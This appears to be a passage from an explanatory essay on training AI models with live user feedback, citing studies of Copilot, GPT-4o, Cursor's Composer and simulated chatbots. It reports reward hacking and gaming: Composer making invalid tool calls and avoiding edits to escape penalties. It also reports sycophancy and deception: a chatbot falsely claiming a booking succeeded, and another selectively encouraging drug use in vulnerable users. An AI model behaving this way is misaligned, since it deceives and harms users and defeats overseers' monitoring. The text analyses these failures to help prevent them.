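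Ranking can also go wrong when the classifier predicts reactions well. Mozannar and colleagues tested what would happen if Copilot chose its suggestions by predicted acceptance. They trained a classifier on only the code and the suggestion (AUC 0.70), then took 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each solution off after every token, giving candidates that ranged from a single token to the complete answer, and looked for the candidate with the highest score.

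When the classifier was given only the description of the problem, the winning candidates were spread evenly over all lengths. When it was also given one or more lines of the solution, in over 60 problems the winner covered no more than the first fifth of the remaining code, and in at least 40 it was a single token.

The likely reason is that a short piece of code has fewer chances to be wrong. If each line of a ten-line suggestion is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the first line is right 90% of the time and the whole suggestion only 35%. A programmer may accept the first line more often, but it saves less work. If the line saves 2 seconds and the whole suggestion 20, the expected savings are 1.8 and 7 seconds. Multiplying the probability of acceptance by the time saved would correct the ranking, though the Copilot log gave poor estimates of time. The classifier was also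 trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which Mozannar and colleagues point out may already have been short.

### When a live trial approves of flattery

A live trial can catch a classifier's mistakes before a full launch only if it measures something the reward leaves out. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, passed its trial. The company completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the chatbot had become too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

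The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding this behaviour in check. The company wrote that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It published no experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes, so the ratings are a likely contributor but not a proven sole cause. The case shows a weakness of relying on a second reward, since each new reward reduces the influence of the existing ones.

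Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users. No test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The company's trials measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users like to hear that they are right, that preference raises both the reward and the trial results.

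In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but training on a signal linked to long-term use can still go wrong. Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted retention, but training on them still produced the goodbyes.

Experiments support the idea that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants nevertheless found the sycophantic answers more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return (Stanford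 University, 2026). They also rated the answers' quality higher, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title. A classifier trained on such ratings could therefore predict them perfectly and still train a chatbot to give worse advice.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this preference in publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. On those prompts, choosing the highest-reward reply from *n* candidates made agreement more common as *n* grew, while on the others it made agreement rarer.

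The researchers suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. They have not tested this. If they are right, the bias will be stronger in systems that learn from users' reactions, because the same person always does both.

They also derive a correction. Whenever the user's claim is false, the designer subtracts from the reward of each agreeing reply

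*β* × log(average of exp(*R*/*β*) for agreeing replies / same average for correcting replies),

or nothing if this is negative. In theory, this keeps agreement from rising above its old level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In practice, the designer needs a way to detect both false claims and agreement. The detector will make mistakes of its own, and training can exploit those as well.

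### Loopholes in live training

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on reactions to nearly the latest version, which avoids the problem of a stale classifier. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it stops being useful. Even with recent data, they found two loopholes in how they converted live use into rewards.

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, the company discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose that a task has a 20% chance of success, and that success earns +1 and failure −1. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns no penalty because the example is discarded. Training therefore made invalid calls more common on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. The company fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them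 as failures.

The other loophole was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer wrote, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Leaving inaction unpenalised is safe for Cursor's Tab feature, but a user who asks an agent to change a program needs the change. The team noticed because it was monitoring the rate of edits, and it changed the reward.

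Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. In a live trial of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These results are encouraging, but the company does not say whether either measure was also part of the reward.

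The argument is strongest where users can see a failure and have reason to complain. Programmers often find out when code doesn't work, and people who type with their eyes see every wrong word. The argument is much weaker for flattery, which users may enjoy, and for failures they can't see.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested such cases with simulated users. In one, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After repeated training on these ratings, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded. Live reactions would reinforce this lie until people discovered that they had no ticket, and they might already have given a thumbs-up by then.

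The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding examples of safe behaviour also had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it kept giving the others sound advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Monitoring a system's average behaviour can therefore miss harm to a small group. The researchers designed the simulated users to respond this way, so the experiment can't show how common such users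 are.

Monitoring works better when designers know what to count. Nie and colleagues compare the length, formatting and emojis of high-scoring and low-scoring replies to spot superficial features before training exaggerates them. Correcting the reward may still not be enough. When they removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages. They now also clean up the conversations used for training.

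Someone has to read the replies to find behaviour that nobody has thought to count. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations from the training data, because a general test may not include the kind of user who triggers the problem.
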